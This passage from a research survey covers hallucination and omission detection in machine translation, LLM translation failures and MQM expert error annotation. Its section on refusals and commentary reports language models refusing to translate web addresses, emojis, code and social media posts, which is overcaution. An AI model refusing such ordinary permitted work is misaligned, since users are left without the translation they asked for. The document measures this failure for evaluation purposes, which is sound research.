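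Under this taxonomy, a wrong name or date is an ordinary mistranslation, because the system attempted to translate that part of the source. An incomplete translation is an omission, though some earlier researchers had counted it as a hallucination. The boundary is harder to draw for single words. In *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) had annotators compare a wrong word with the source word it might correspond to. They asked whether the two words belong to the same general category of meaning, whether they are semantically connected, and whether the annotator could think of a reasonable theory of how one led to the other. The word is a hallucination only if all three answers are no.

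By these rules, output A, "The authority rejected the application", contains no hallucination, because every word has a counterpart in the German. It omits one word, "nicht". HalOmi grades severity by the number of words affected (one or two, three or more, or all or nearly all), so this omission falls in the mildest class. Dale and colleagues acknowledge that this grading does not measure how badly the meaning suffers. An omission that reverses a decision can therefore be graded as less severe than the omission of a subordinate clause.

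### Five signals of detachment

A hallucination detector gives every translation a score and flags those beyond some threshold. It has to work without a reference translation, since people who already have a good translation rarely need a machine translation. Internal detectors use numbers from inside the translation system, while external detectors use a separate model.

The simplest internal signal is the probability that the system gave its own output. The probability of a whole sentence shrinks with every added word, so Guerreiro and colleagues averaged the logarithms over the L tokens of the output:

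Seq-Logprob = (1/L) × [ log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | y₁, x) + … + log P(y_L | y₁, …, y_L₋₁, x) ]

A low value means the system gave no continuation a high probability. In HalOmi's English-to-Spanish examples, a correct translation of a long sentence scores −0.74, or a typical probability of 48% per token. Given only a timestamp, the system produced a Spanish sentence about social security law, which scores −2.40, or 9%. But the one-word text "Kemet.", correctly left unchanged, scores even lower, at −2.76. Rare words and very short texts get low probabilities even when the translation is right.

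A second signal is disagreement. Dropout switches off random parts of a network, normally only during training. Guerreiro and colleagues left it on while translating, generated ten alternative outputs h₁ to h₁₀, and averaged their similarity to the original output y:

average similarity = (1/10) × [ SIM(h₁, y) + … + SIM(h₁₀, y) ]

SIM here is METEOR, a word-matching score. If small changes to the network produce ten unrelated sentences, the original probably had little support in the source. (Researchers later tried similar signals on language models' answers.)

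The third approach estimates how much the source contributed to each output word, relative to the words already written. Xu and colleagues did this with layerwise relevance propagation. The method assigns a relevance of 1 to a predicted word and passes it back through the network, layer by layer. At each layer, it divides a unit's relevance among the units that fed into it, in proportion to their positive contributions. At the input, the shares of all source tokens and earlier output tokens still add up to 1.

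Xu and colleagues compared about 2,200 hallucinations, which they had provoked by altering source sentences, with translations of the unaltered originals. The source share was slightly higher in the hallucinations, although one would expect it to be low. The hallucinations differed in that the source contribution came from a few tokens and hardly changed from one output word to the next. In a sound translation, the relevant part of the source shifts as the sentence proceeds. A detector built on these patterns also did well on natural hallucinations in English-to-Chinese and German-to-English translation.

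Another method, ALTI, also estimates how much the source and the earlier output each contribute to a prediction, by tracking how tokens influence one another across layers. Its hallucination score is the source's average contribution to each output word. Dale and colleagues added a reverse version that calculates how much each source word contributed to the output, to identify unused source words.

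The fourth signal uses the attention weights. *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) averages the weights from the decoder's last layer over all output words. This gives each of the n source tokens a share πᵢ, and the shares add up to 1. The paper then measures how much attention would have to move to turn this pattern into a normal one.

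Their first answer compares the pattern with perfectly even attention. If every move costs the same, the distance is

½ × ( |π₁ − 1/n| + |π₂ − 1/n| + … + |πₙ − 1/n| )

The first score is 0.75 when all the attention is on the full stop of a four-token source sentence, and 0 when attention is spread evenly. Good translations don't spread attention perfectly evenly, so the second score compares the attention pattern with those of up to 1,000 good translations of similar length. It is the average distance to the four nearest patterns, and this distance also takes into account how far along the sentence the attention has to move. The combined detector uses the first score when it is extreme and the second otherwise.

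The fifth signal comes from outside the translation system. LaBSE, a multilingual model trained on more than 20 billion sentences, turns a sentence in any of its languages into a list of numbers. It was trained to pick out a sentence's true translation from among wrong ones, so sentences with the same meaning get similar lists. The detection score is the cosine of the angle between the source's list and the output's, which is near 1 for a good match.

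### What worked on German to English

Hallucinations are too rare to find by random sampling. Earlier estimates put them at 0.2% to 2% of translations for familiar kinds of text, and Guerreiro, Voita and Martins had 1.3 million translations to search. They therefore took the translations that each detector scored worst, plus a sample from the rest of its worst 0.4%, and gave all 3,415 to professional translators to assess. Even in this selection, 2,048 translations were correct and 1,073 had ordinary errors. Only 294 were hallucinations, of which 86 were oscillatory, 90 strongly detached and 118 fully detached.

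The system's own log-probability detected hallucinations better than any other method that needed no reference translation. It did about as well as COMET, a metric trained on human quality scores that did use a reference. Rules designed to catch hallucinations did badly. A rule for repeated phrases raised no false alarms but found only 32 of the 86 oscillatory hallucinations. Another rule flagged outputs that recurred for different source sentences, but 18 of the 47 it flagged were correct translations.

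COMET-QE, the version of COMET that works without a reference, was one of the worst detectors. It flagged many bad translations but did not score hallucinations lower than milder errors, and it missed almost all the fully detached hallucinations. Guerreiro and colleagues suspected that its training data had contained too few terrible translations. It was still useful for choosing among alternative translations. For each of 200 translations flagged for their log-probability, they generated ten new versions with dropout and kept the one COMET-QE scored highest. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and hallucinations fell by two-thirds. Most of the hallucinations had therefore arisen by chance during generation, and the system could avoid them when it translated the same sentences again.

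The optimal transport study used the same annotated translations. Its main measure, AUROC, is the percent chance that a detector ranks a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random translation that isn't a hallucination, so random guessing would score about 50.

| Detector | All | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Oscillatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 83.4 | 95.6 | 80.2 | 71.1 |
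| Optimal transport, combined | 87.2 | 96.6 | 78.9 | 85.7 |
| LaBSE similarity | 91.7 | 98.9 | 89.7 | 84.6 |
| CometKiwi quality estimation | 87.0 | 87.8 | 81.8 | 93.0 |

CometKiwi, a later relative of COMET-QE whose training data included hallucinations, did much better, especially on repetition. The failure of quality estimation in the first study was therefore partly specific to COMET-QE.

These scores make the detectors look more useful than they would be in practice. To catch 90% of the hallucinations, LaBSE would also have flagged 27% of the other translations, and log-probability would have flagged 59%. These rates should be lower on everyday text, since the other translations were chosen for this set because a detector had flagged them as suspicious. However, the hallucinations were not very varied. In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, Vasileva and Sim (2026) counted 104 mentions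 of friendly and helpful staff in the examples they took from this dataset.

### Eighteen directions instead of one

HalOmi tested whether any of this held for other languages. Dale and colleagues used the smallest version of NLLB-200, Meta's translation system for 200 languages. They paired English with five languages with plenty of training data (Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Spanish) and three with little (Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba), and Spanish with Yoruba, all in both directions. Professional translators marked the hallucinated and omitted words. *OTTAWA* (2024), which tests a detector based on matching words between source and output, reports that HalOmi has 2,865 examples in total.

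Each score below is the share of translation pairs that a detector ranked correctly by severity, averaged over the 18 directions, so guessing would again score 0.5. "Provoked" hallucinations come from the same system after the researchers weakened the connection between its encoder and decoder.

| Detector | Natural hallucinations | Provoked hallucinations | Natural omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
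| ALTI, source share per output word | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| ALTI, use of each source word | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Optimal transport on attention | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| COMET-QE | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| LaBSE similarity | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.64 |

Log-probability remained effective, but optimal transport, which had beaten it on German to English, fell almost to chance on natural hallucinations. Dale and colleagues had to rebuild the optimal transport detector without the original code, but their version roughly reproduced its earlier results on the earlier data. One possible reason for the drop is that NLLB puts about 75% of its attention on the marker that ends the source, though removing the marker from the calculation helped little. The ranking of ALTI and log-probability also reverses between the first two columns, which is a reason for caution about the whole line of research that began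 with disturbed inputs.

The detectors' rankings reversed even more sharply in individual translation directions than in the averages. When the task was to detect hallucinations and omissions together, LaBSE scored 0.82 from English to Yoruba and log-probability 0.58. From Manipuri to English, log-probability scored 0.81 and LaBSE 0.60. A detector that tests whether source and output entail each other averaged 0.79 for the well-resourced languages and 0.52 for the others. External models depend on their own training data, which is scarce for the same languages. The exception was BLASER-QE, which averaged 0.85 for the well-resourced languages and 0.79 for the others. Meta had built it on sentence representations for a very large number of languages and trained it to predict similarity of meaning. A detector chosen only for its results on German and English could easily be the wrong one for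 Manipuri.

Omissions were harder to detect than hallucinations because log-probability is averaged over the words in the output, so a missing word adds nothing to the average. A translation such as "The authority rejected the application" can leave out part of the source and still consist entirely of likely words. ALTI's usual score has the same problem, and its result of 0.48 was no better than guessing. The best omission detector looks for source words that contributed little to the translation. The omission test was also stricter, because Dale and colleagues had first removed all hallucinated translations, which included most of the complete omissions.

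Even a source-side score averages over the sentence, so it may not fall much when the system ignores one "nicht" but uses the other words well. HalOmi therefore includes a second task, identifying the individual words that are hallucinated or missing. On this task, ALTI contributions did better than log-probability, and combining the two did better still. For hallucinations in the well-resourced languages, it also helped to subtract from a word's log-probability the value the system gave it when the source was empty. The difference approximates the logarithm of the bracketed term in the previous section's equation, which is the part of a word's probability that depends on the source.

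### Refusals, commentary and small inventions

All of these results come from systems built only to translate. General-purpose language models translate because a prompt tells them to, so they can also fail by doing something other than translating. In one case from *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023), a model asked to translate a sentence into Vietnamese replied, in Vietnamese, that the sentence was in English and so could not be translated. *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (2025) accordingly treats detachment from the instruction and detachment from the source as separate failures. Leading models had a 0% hallucination rate on the older test sets but a substantial rate on the paper's new benchmark, so a perfect score on the older sets is weak evidence that a current model doesn't hallucinate.

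In *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs*, Briakou, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined the outputs of eight language models submitted to WMT in 2024. Refusals were the most common departure from plain translation. Some models refused to translate text that seemed harmful or copyrighted, while others refused web addresses, emojis and code. Social media posts accounted for 68% of the refusals and news for 3%. Models also added notes or offered several translations, mostly when the source was short and lacked context. GPT-4 did almost none of this, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the most.

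This affected the evaluation results. An automatic metric put Gemini in the top group for two of eight languages, but that rose to six after Briakou and colleagues removed every source that had made any of the models verbose (less than 13% of the total). Human annotators also marked such outputs inconsistently, labelling them as additions, omissions or non-translations, with penalties ranging from 5 to 25 points. A refusal arguably deserves a heavy penalty because the user gets no translation, but that reason doesn't apply to two good translations with a note on when to use each. Briakou and colleagues found that a prompt asking for only the translation worked quite well against commentary, but they did not expect such measures to deal with every refusal.

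Two contributions to WMT in 2026 address these outputs, according to Machine Translate's *WMT26*. Vasileva's challenge set, "I'm Sorry, I Can't Translate That", covers refusals, overgeneration (output beyond what the source calls for) and hallucination. TransClean, by Qian and Scherrer, tests programs that extract the translation from the surrounding text. WMT also began to let the makers of such test sets specify the prompt, which is important because a different prompt may remove the commentary that a challenge set of this kind is meant to provoke.

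For languages with little training data, older kinds of failure persist alongside the new ones. *FilBench* (2025) manually checked 100 failures by GPT-4o on Filipino generation tasks, including translation, and attributed 47% to overgeneration, 34% to not following instructions and 19% to hallucination. *Synthetic Fluency* (2025) examined translation into Irish and found invented words that look Irish. The study had dropped Copilot and Gemini after a pilot because of long-winded answers and refusals.

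*Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on sentences about COVID-19 in 36 languages. Asked for Kurmanji Kurdish, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered entirely in Sorani, a different variety. Some systems had BLEU scores below 5 (out of 100) when translating from English into languages such as Dinka, which is spoken in South Sudan. Bansal and colleagues attribute the language models' low scores to hallucination. GPT-5.4-mini counted as supporting all 36 languages, but this meant only that its output was usually not a blank, a refusal, a repetition or in the wrong language, which is all that an aid worker who cannot read Dinka could check. The Google and Anthropic models in the study were small, inexpensive ones, so their larger models may do better.

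In well-resourced languages the difficult cases are now much smaller. Vasileva and Sim, who work for the translation company Language Weaver, found that their quality estimation model was rating some outputs as good when human annotators had found content that was not in the source. They divide overgeneration into four kinds:

- Oscillatory: the same word over and over, as in older systems.
- Detached: nearly everything is absent from the source. They include refusals here.
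- Partially detached: a translation with extra material, such as "Translation into Italian:" at the front.
- Minimally detached: a good translation with one or two plausible extra words.

Vasileva and Sim's example of the last kind is an English sentence about "its nuclear and ballistic missile program", which the Dutch output calls North Korea's. They also call such inventions confabulations. LaBSE was inadequate for detecting them, because two extra words on the right subject barely change what a sentence is about. Attention weights were not available when the company checks translations. So Vasileva and Sim ran a program that matches each output word to source words, and flagged any run of two or more unmatched output words.

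On the 2024 WMT outputs, the program found all 54 overgenerations, and 89% of its alarms were correct. But the test was easy, because Vasileva and Sim had chosen translations that human annotators scored either below 10 or at a perfect 100. On 197 English-to-Italian translations with 22 minimal additions, the program found 17 but raised 59 false alarms. It missed the other five because each was a single word, such as "breathtaking" added to a description of a terrace's sea view. Vasileva and Sim's quality estimation model, further trained on artificial overgenerations, raised no false alarms but found only four of the 22.

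### When an addition helps

Many of the false alarms came from ordinary differences between languages, such as "get" becoming three Italian words. Three of the 59 were additions that a good translator might make on purpose, which translation scholars call explicitation. Vasileva and Sim found more examples in newer outputs, where "NSW government architect" became the architect of the government of New South Wales and "A&E" became the Italian for emergency room. Few Italian readers would know these abbreviations, so a literal translation would have conveyed less. Similarly, "Al's was around the corner" became "Al's shop was around the corner".

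A reasonable test is whether someone with the whole source text could confirm the added words. This test allows "New South Wales" but not "breathtaking". "Shop" depends on what the text has already said about Al, who might own a bar. Similarly, if an earlier sentence names North Korea, the translation has only replaced a pronoun with a name. If not, the model has guessed, and has attributed to someone else an accusation against a particular state. A detector that compares single sentences cannot distinguish these cases. Whether an output is an error also depends on where the reader will use it. When the source was just "1/3", one model replied that it needed no translation and then offered a version in Japanese characters, which is sensible in a chat but an error in a spreadsheet.

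Human annotators, too, sometimes mark helpful additions as hallucinations. One source sentence in HalOmi calls Newt Gingrich a former "Speaker of the House", and the Spanish output gives the chamber its full name, "Cámara de Representantes". The annotators marked "de Representantes" as a hallucination, so detectors that did not flag it lost credit.

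## Expert error annotation with MQM, 2014 to 2021

HalOmi's annotators looked for two kinds of error, but companies that sell translations have to look for every kind, including wrong technical terms and badly formatted dates. Many of these companies came to rely on standard checklists, and Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) grew out of them. In MQM, an expert marks each error in a translation and gives it a category and a severity, and a formula uses these to calculate a score.

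### From company checklists to a shared vocabulary

*Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (Lommel, Burchardt and Uszkoreit, 2013) describes two checklists that companies used well beyond their original purpose. LISA, a trade association, developed one with 25 error types in the 1990s for software and documents. SAE International, which sets engineering standards, released the other in 2001 for car service manuals, with seven error types. Reviewers also recorded how severe each error was, so misspelling "receive" lowered the score less than leaving "not" out of a critical instruction. The score was usually a percentage, and a customer might accept only translations that scored 99% or more.

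Companies also altered the lists to suit their own work, which made the scores hard to compare. Lommel, Uszkoreit and Burchardt (2014), in *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM)*, point out that a translation scoring 99% under one version might score 93% under another. LISA was drafting a more adaptable list when it closed in 2011. QTLaunchPad, an EU-funded project, then took up the idea. Its researchers merged the error types from existing checklists and error-checking software into one hierarchy, which had 114 types by October 2014. Evaluators choose the few types that a job requires, and two companies that choose different types can still mean the same thing by "omission".

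This approach is called analytic because the score comes from individual errors. Carroll's scales and Direct Assessment are holistic because the rater gives an overall judgment. Analytic evaluation takes more work, but it shows a developer what to fix and a customer why a translation failed.

### Accuracy and its subtypes

A 2018 draft from W3C's *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Community Group* groups the error types into eight dimensions: accuracy, fluency, terminology, style, locale convention (such as the format of addresses), design, internationalization and verity. Accuracy covers what machine translation researchers call adequacy. These are its main types:

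| Type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | The output misrepresents the source's content | A warning not to give doses above 200 mg becomes an instruction to give them |
| Omission | Content of the source is missing | A paragraph has disappeared |
| Addition | The output contains text that is not in the source | Part of another translation, pasted in by accident |
| Untranslated text | Words remain in the source language | "Schaue" in an English sentence |

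Mistranslation has narrower subtypes for wrong numbers, names and dates, and for idioms translated literally, such as a Hungarian question about feeling overwhelmed that comes out as "Are your snow boots full?" The draft also lists over-translation, where the output is more specific than the source, but does not count it as an error if the target language requires the extra detail.

The dosage example shows how to classify output A, "The authority rejected the application." Under HalOmi's rules, the missing "nicht" was a mild omission, but the MQM draft classes a lost negation as a mistranslation because the sentence now states the opposite. Anyone who counts only omissions in MQM data would therefore miss such errors.

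Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, stress that accuracy in MQM means the match between source and translation, not truth, so a correct translation of a false statement contains no accuracy error. MQM's verity dimension comes closer to checking a text against the world, though in practice it is mostly about whether content suits its readers. For example, an American employment contract, faithfully translated for use in Spain, may contain terms that are contrary to Spanish law. An evaluator can't find this problem by comparing the two texts, and has to know where and by whom the translation will be used.

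The first published results from applying MQM to machine translation showed that its categories were hard to apply consistently. In *Using a New Analytic Measure for the Annotation and Analysis*, Lommel, Burchardt and colleagues (2014) had nine translation companies annotate translations between English and German or Spanish. The sentences were "near misses", with no more than three easily corrected errors. Mistranslation was the most common error type, at 21% of all errors, but the annotators' word-by-word agreement, measured by kappa, averaged only 0.30. Annotators could not reliably tell wrong terminology from mistranslation, and tended to choose "terminology" for shorter stretches of text whether or not these contained technical terms. The researchers merged the two categories in later work.

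Severity is a separate decision from category. The 2024 account by Lommel and colleagues describes four levels:

- Neutral: a matter of preference, or a fault that was not the translator's. It carries no penalty.
- Minor: an error with limited effect on how usable, understandable or reliable the text is.
- Major: an error that seriously affects any of these, for instance by changing the meaning significantly or by appearing in a prominent place.
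- Critical: an error that makes the whole text unfit for its purpose or risks serious physical, financial or reputational harm.

### A version for research

MQM reached the centre of machine translation research through a study at Google. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, argued that any score for a translation implicitly depends on noticing its errors, so raters should record them. Their procedure was as follows:

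1. A professional translator, who is a native speaker of the target language, reads the source and the output with the whole document in view.
2. The translator highlights each error. Two mistranslated words count as two errors, but if one stretch of text has several things wrong with it, only the most severe counts.
3. The translator gives each error a category and a severity, using the document to decide doubtful cases.
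4. If a segment has more than five errors, the translator marks only the five most severe. If it is too garbled for that, the whole segment gets a single label, "non-translation".

The Google team left out the critical level. Whether an error is critical depends on what the text is for, which nobody knows when testing a general-purpose system, and they expected raters to disagree about it. The remaining errors have these weights:

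| Error | Penalty points |
|---|---|
| Non-translation | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Any other minor error | 1 |
| Neutral remark | 0 |

Minor punctuation errors cost little because they mostly affect appearance and software can easily correct them. A missing comma that changes the meaning, as in "Let's eat, grandma", is a major error and costs the full 5 points. With M for the number of major errors, m for minor errors other than punctuation and p for minor punctuation errors, one rater's penalty for a segment is

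penalty = 5M + m + 0.1p, or 25 for a non-translation

The segment's score is the average over its raters, and the system's score is the average over segments. Scores run from 0 (perfect) to 25, so lower is better. Applied to the two outputs about the authority's decision, the formula gives:

| Output | Errors | MQM penalty | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "The authority rejected the application." | One major accuracy error | 5 | 0.51 |
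| B: "The authority have not rejected application." | Two minor grammar errors | 2 | 0.42 |

BLEU ranked A above B, and MQM reverses that ranking only if enough raters notice the reversal in A's meaning. If one of three raters overlooks it, A's average penalty falls to 3.3, which is still worse than B's. If two overlook it, A's average falls to 1.7 and A ranks above B again.

### The 2020 results, rated again

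To see what difference expert annotation made, Freitag and colleagues re-rated translations from WMT's 2020 news task. They used 1,418 segments for English to German and 2,000 for Chinese to English, with ten translations of each segment. Humans wrote three of the ten German translations and two of the ten English ones. Six professional translators worked on each language pair, with three rating each segment, which produced over 100,000 ratings.

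The original ratings had come from researchers and translators for German, and from crowd workers comparing the outputs with a reference for Chinese to English. The new ranking was very different:

| Language pair | Translation | Original rank | MQM rank | MQM penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | Human B | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| English to German | Human A | 4 | 2 | 0.91 |
| English to German | Human P | 10 | 3 | 1.41 |
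| English to German | Tohoku-AIP-NTT (best machine) | 3 | 4 | 2.02 |
| English to German | Online-B | 5 | 9 | 2.48 |
| Chinese to English | Human A | not rated | 1 | 3.43 |
| Chinese to English | Human B | 9 | 2 | 3.62 |
| Chinese to English | VolcTrans (best machine) | 1 | 3 | 5.03 |
| Chinese to English | DiDi_NLP | 2 | 9 | 5.48 |

In both language pairs, every human translation now beat every machine translation by a wide margin. For Chinese to English, the original ranking correlated negatively with the experts' ranking. Human P, which linguists had produced by rewording an existing translation as much as possible, rose from last place to third. Freitag's team concluded that less expert raters favour literal translations because these are easier to check. A rater who has to highlight an error can't so easily penalise a translation just for being free.

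However, the change seems to have come more from the raters' expertise than from error marking. Freitag's team also had crowd workers and a separate group of professionals rate the same outputs on a simple scale from 0 to 6, with the documents in view. The professionals again ranked every human translation above the machine translations, and their ranking mostly matched MQM's. The crowd workers put a machine first for Chinese to English and Human B seventh, though their results were noisier because they gave only one rating per segment and the professionals gave three. Freitag's team thought the simple scale was good enough for a campaign like WMT if professionals used it, but expected MQM to become necessary as systems got closer to human quality and to one another.

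The scores for the two language pairs are not directly comparable. The best human translation from Chinese into English lost 2.71 points per segment to major errors, or about one major error in every two segments. The best human translation from English into German had about one in every 23 segments. Translating Chinese into English is probably harder than translating English into German, but the raters were also different people. Among the Chinese-to-English raters, average penalties ranged from 3.50 to 6.27. These differences between raters affect comparisons within a language pair much less, because each rater judged all ten versions of a document.

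### Which errors separated humans from machines

MQM's categories show where the gap came from. These are the average penalties per segment for the standard human translations (without Human P) and for all the machine systems:

| Error type | German: human | German: machine | English: human | English: machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 0.296 | 1.285 | 1.687 | 3.218 |
| Omission | 0.070 | 0.091 | 0.646 | 0.505 |
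| Addition | 0.067 | 0.025 | 0.110 | 0.025 |
| All accuracy errors | 0.457 | 1.492 | 2.444 | 3.748 |
| All fluency errors | 0.150 | 0.320 | 0.535 | 0.593 |
| All errors | 0.829 | 2.408 | 3.525 | 5.327 |

Mistranslation accounts for most of the difference between machine and professional translations. Machine translations from Chinese were almost as fluent as human ones, but their accuracy penalty was about one and a half times as high. Accuracy errors were also far more likely to be serious. In German, raters called 24% of them major, compared with 2% of fluency errors. An evaluator who judged only fluency would have missed most of this difference.

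Human translators did worse than machines on additions in both languages, and on omissions in English. Freitag's team suggested that translators sometimes give up a little accuracy to make a text read better. Some of the additions may have been helpful explanations, such as "the government of New South Wales", but MQM has no separate category for these. A low addition score is therefore weak evidence that a system is more faithful than a person.

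### Metrics that beat the original raters

Freitag's team also compared the automatic metrics submitted to WMT in 2020 with the new ratings. Almost all of the metrics matched the experts' ranking of the machine systems more closely than the original human raters had. The team highlighted metrics built on pre-trained embeddings, which represent word meanings as lists of numbers learned from large amounts of text.

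This result comes from only seven machine systems for German and eight for English. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical order) between metrics and experts was 0.64 for German and 0.44 for English, and chance could easily explain the English figure. Simple word-matching metrics such as BLEU averaged 0.68 for German, so the newer methods had no consistent advantage. When the researchers included the human translations, the averages fell to 0.12 and 0.16. The metrics could rank the machine systems against one another, but they did not score the human translations higher, even though those were better.

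These findings still changed how the field tests metrics. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) reports that WMT's metrics task has used MQM ratings as its standard since 2021. The obstacle to using MQM is the cost of expert ratings. Freitag's team estimated that a reliable ranking takes about 950 ratings per system for English to German and 3,700 for Chinese to English, preferably spread over many documents with three consecutive sentences from each.

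### Why a major error costs five points

The original MQM standard recommended 10 points for a major error. Freitag and colleagues kept minor errors at 1 and tried weights from 1 to 10 for major ones, recalculating the system ranking on resampled data. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between keeping the ranking stable and telling systems apart. That is a good reason for a competition to use it, but it does not show that a major error harms a reader five times as much as a minor one.

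Any weight above 2 for a major error puts B ahead of A, so their order does not depend on the exact weight. Within one segment, the limit of five errors means that minor errors can at most equal a single major one. The choice of weight matters more when a system's score combines thousands of segments. A system with one major error in every ten segments and no other errors scores 0.5, the same as a system with one minor error in every two segments.

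Other evaluators have chosen other weights. *Unify word-level and span-level tasks* (2023) gives those for WMT's 2023 quality estimation task, in which programs had to predict MQM scores. The European Parliament multiplies minor, major and critical errors by 50, 150 and 1,500 when it evaluates translations. With a minor error set to 1, the schemes compare as follows:

| Scheme | Major | Critical |
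|---|---|---|
| Original MQM recommendation | 10 | 100 |
| Google's research version, 2021 | 5 | not used |
| WMT quality estimation task, 2023 | 5 | 10 |
| MQM default, 2024 | 5 | 25 |
| European Parliament | 3 | 30 |

WMT's quality estimation task gives a critical error the weight of two major ones, while the European Parliament gives it the weight of ten. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) compared four sets of weights on translated user-generated content. Weights of 1, 5 and 10 for minor, major and critical errors gave the most stable ranking, but with a correlation of only 0.27.

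MQM's developers do not regard any of these numbers as universal. Lommel and colleagues say that each organisation should set its own values, with steps between levels that grow steeply to reflect rising risk. They describe an organisation that used old evaluations in which reviewers had marked errors and separately judged whether the translation was acceptable. It chose the weights that best reproduced those judgments, then tested them on new translations. The weights are therefore based on human judgment, but only for that organisation's texts and standards.

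### Adding up errors

Adding up errors treats each one as a separate harm. Kocmi and colleagues give a counterexample in which a system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" with a German verb for entering data. The wrong verb also required a different auxiliary, so the annotator marked two places for a single mistake. The MQM developers agree that errors are not independent and that some occur only because of others.

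Kocmi's team asked annotators to mark errors and then give an overall score. The overall scores agreed better with WMT's expert MQM ratings than sums of the error marks did, though the difference was small for one of the two groups (a correlation of 0.250 against 0.236). *IndicMT Eval* (2022), a dataset for Indian languages, had already combined the two methods by asking experts to mark at most five errors and then give a score out of 25.

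Length causes another problem. If a text and its translation are both repeated, the penalty doubles although the quality is the same, as Kocmi's team pointed out. This makes long segments look worse than short ones. The five-error limit reduces the effect but creates a different distortion, because a paragraph with nine major errors gets the same 25 points as one with five. *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (2026) notes that WMT's 2023 ratings simply added up the points for each segment, unlike the current MQM standard, which takes the number of words into account:

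raw score = 100 − 100 × (penalty points / words evaluated)

The developers recommend a further step called calibration. A customer decides how many penalty points per thousand words are acceptable and what the pass mark should be, and the formula rescales scores so that a text with exactly that many points gets the pass mark. If 5 points are acceptable and the pass mark is 90, each point per thousand words lowers the score by 2. A 2,000-word contract with one major and three minor errors has 8 points, or 4 per thousand words, and scores 92.

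Even this does not account for Lommel and colleagues' finding that people's tolerance for errors grows more slowly than the length of the text. A large buyer of translations told them that one major mistranslation should fail a one-page sample, but that three or four, not seven, should fail a seven-page sample. Readers who have already met errors become more alert to the next ones. The developers therefore offer a version in which the number of acceptable errors grows with the logarithm of the length.

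They also reject scores for single sentences, because experts disagree too much about individual errors. They cite earlier work showing that a stable rating needs more than 200 sentences. Each of Google's system scores is an average across 1,418 or 2,000 segments, well above that minimum, but the score of any one segment remains uncertain.

### One dangerous error

Dividing by length makes it easier for a long text to score well despite a serious error. Suppose output A is one sentence in an otherwise perfect letter of 1,000 words. Its 5 points reduce the letter's raw score to 99.5, exactly the pass mark that the developers give as an example for legal translation. The letter therefore passes even though it tells the applicant the opposite of what the authority decided.

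Treating the error as critical, at 25 points, would lower the score to 97.5. The translation would then fail the legal standard but still pass the developers' example threshold of 97.2 for technical help written by users. A heavier weight therefore isn't always enough to fail a translation, and many companies have a separate rule that a single critical error fails the whole translation, whatever its score. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) tested such a rule on translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen. Counting passes and failures revealed differences in reliability that average scores had not fully captured. These differences matter most to readers who can't check the Greek.

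The research version of MQM has no critical level, so this rule cannot be applied there. The omission was defensible because Freitag's team was ranking systems with no particular reader in mind. They also regarded the annotations as more fundamental than any one score, and published them so that others could weight the errors differently. Someone choosing a system for official letters could ignore the average and count the segments with a major accuracy error, a test that output A fails and output B passes.

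## Cheaper and more consistent human annotation, 2022 to 2026

An MQM score depends on which errors the rater marks, and experts given the same translation often mark different ones. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared three independent rounds of expert MQM annotation of WMT's 2023 data. They measured agreement with F1, which is 1 when two raters mark exactly the same errors and 0 when they have none in common. It combines precision (P), the share of one rater's errors that match the other's, with recall (R), the share of the other's errors that the first rater found:

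F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| What counts as a match | F1 between experts |
|---|---|
| Error spans that share at least one character | 0.51 |
| The same, counting how many characters they share | 0.43 |
| Overlapping spans, both major | 0.45 |
| Overlapping spans, both minor | 0.33 |
| Overlapping spans, both mistranslation | 0.37 |
| Overlapping spans, both omission | 0.36 |
| Overlapping spans, both addition | 0.26 |
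| Segments in which both found no error | 0.10 |

The last figure is low partly because many segments were long, and raters often disagree about whether a nearly perfect passage has a small flaw.

### Why raters' markings differ

Two raters who see output A, "The authority rejected the application", may both notice that it dropped "nicht", but one highlights "rejected" and the other the whole sentence. Or one of them may overlook the error. With output B, "The authority have not rejected application", they may truly disagree about whether "have" is an error, because a British rater might accept the plural verb that an American marks as wrong.

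Raters disagree mostly about whether there is an error in a given place, not about where it begins and ends. Counting shared characters lowers F1 only from 0.51 to 0.43. Raters are also inconsistent with themselves. When Kocmi and colleagues had MQM annotators repeat their work after two months, only 29% of the errors overlapped with ones the same person had marked before.

One way to tell missed errors from real disagreement is to show raters the errors that someone else has marked. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) did this with professional translators in *MQM Re-Annotation*. The translators could delete, change or add error annotations, and did not know where the existing ones came from. The percentages below are relative to the number of errors already marked, with Chinese to English first and English to German second.

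| Action | Own errors | A colleague's errors | A program's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 11%, 10% | 25%, 21% | 29%, 25% |
| Changed | 8%, 6% | 13%, 12% | 23%, 28% |
| Kept as they were | 81%, 83% | 62%, 67% | 48%, 48% |
| Added | 30%, 41% | 59%, 55% | 174%, 202% |

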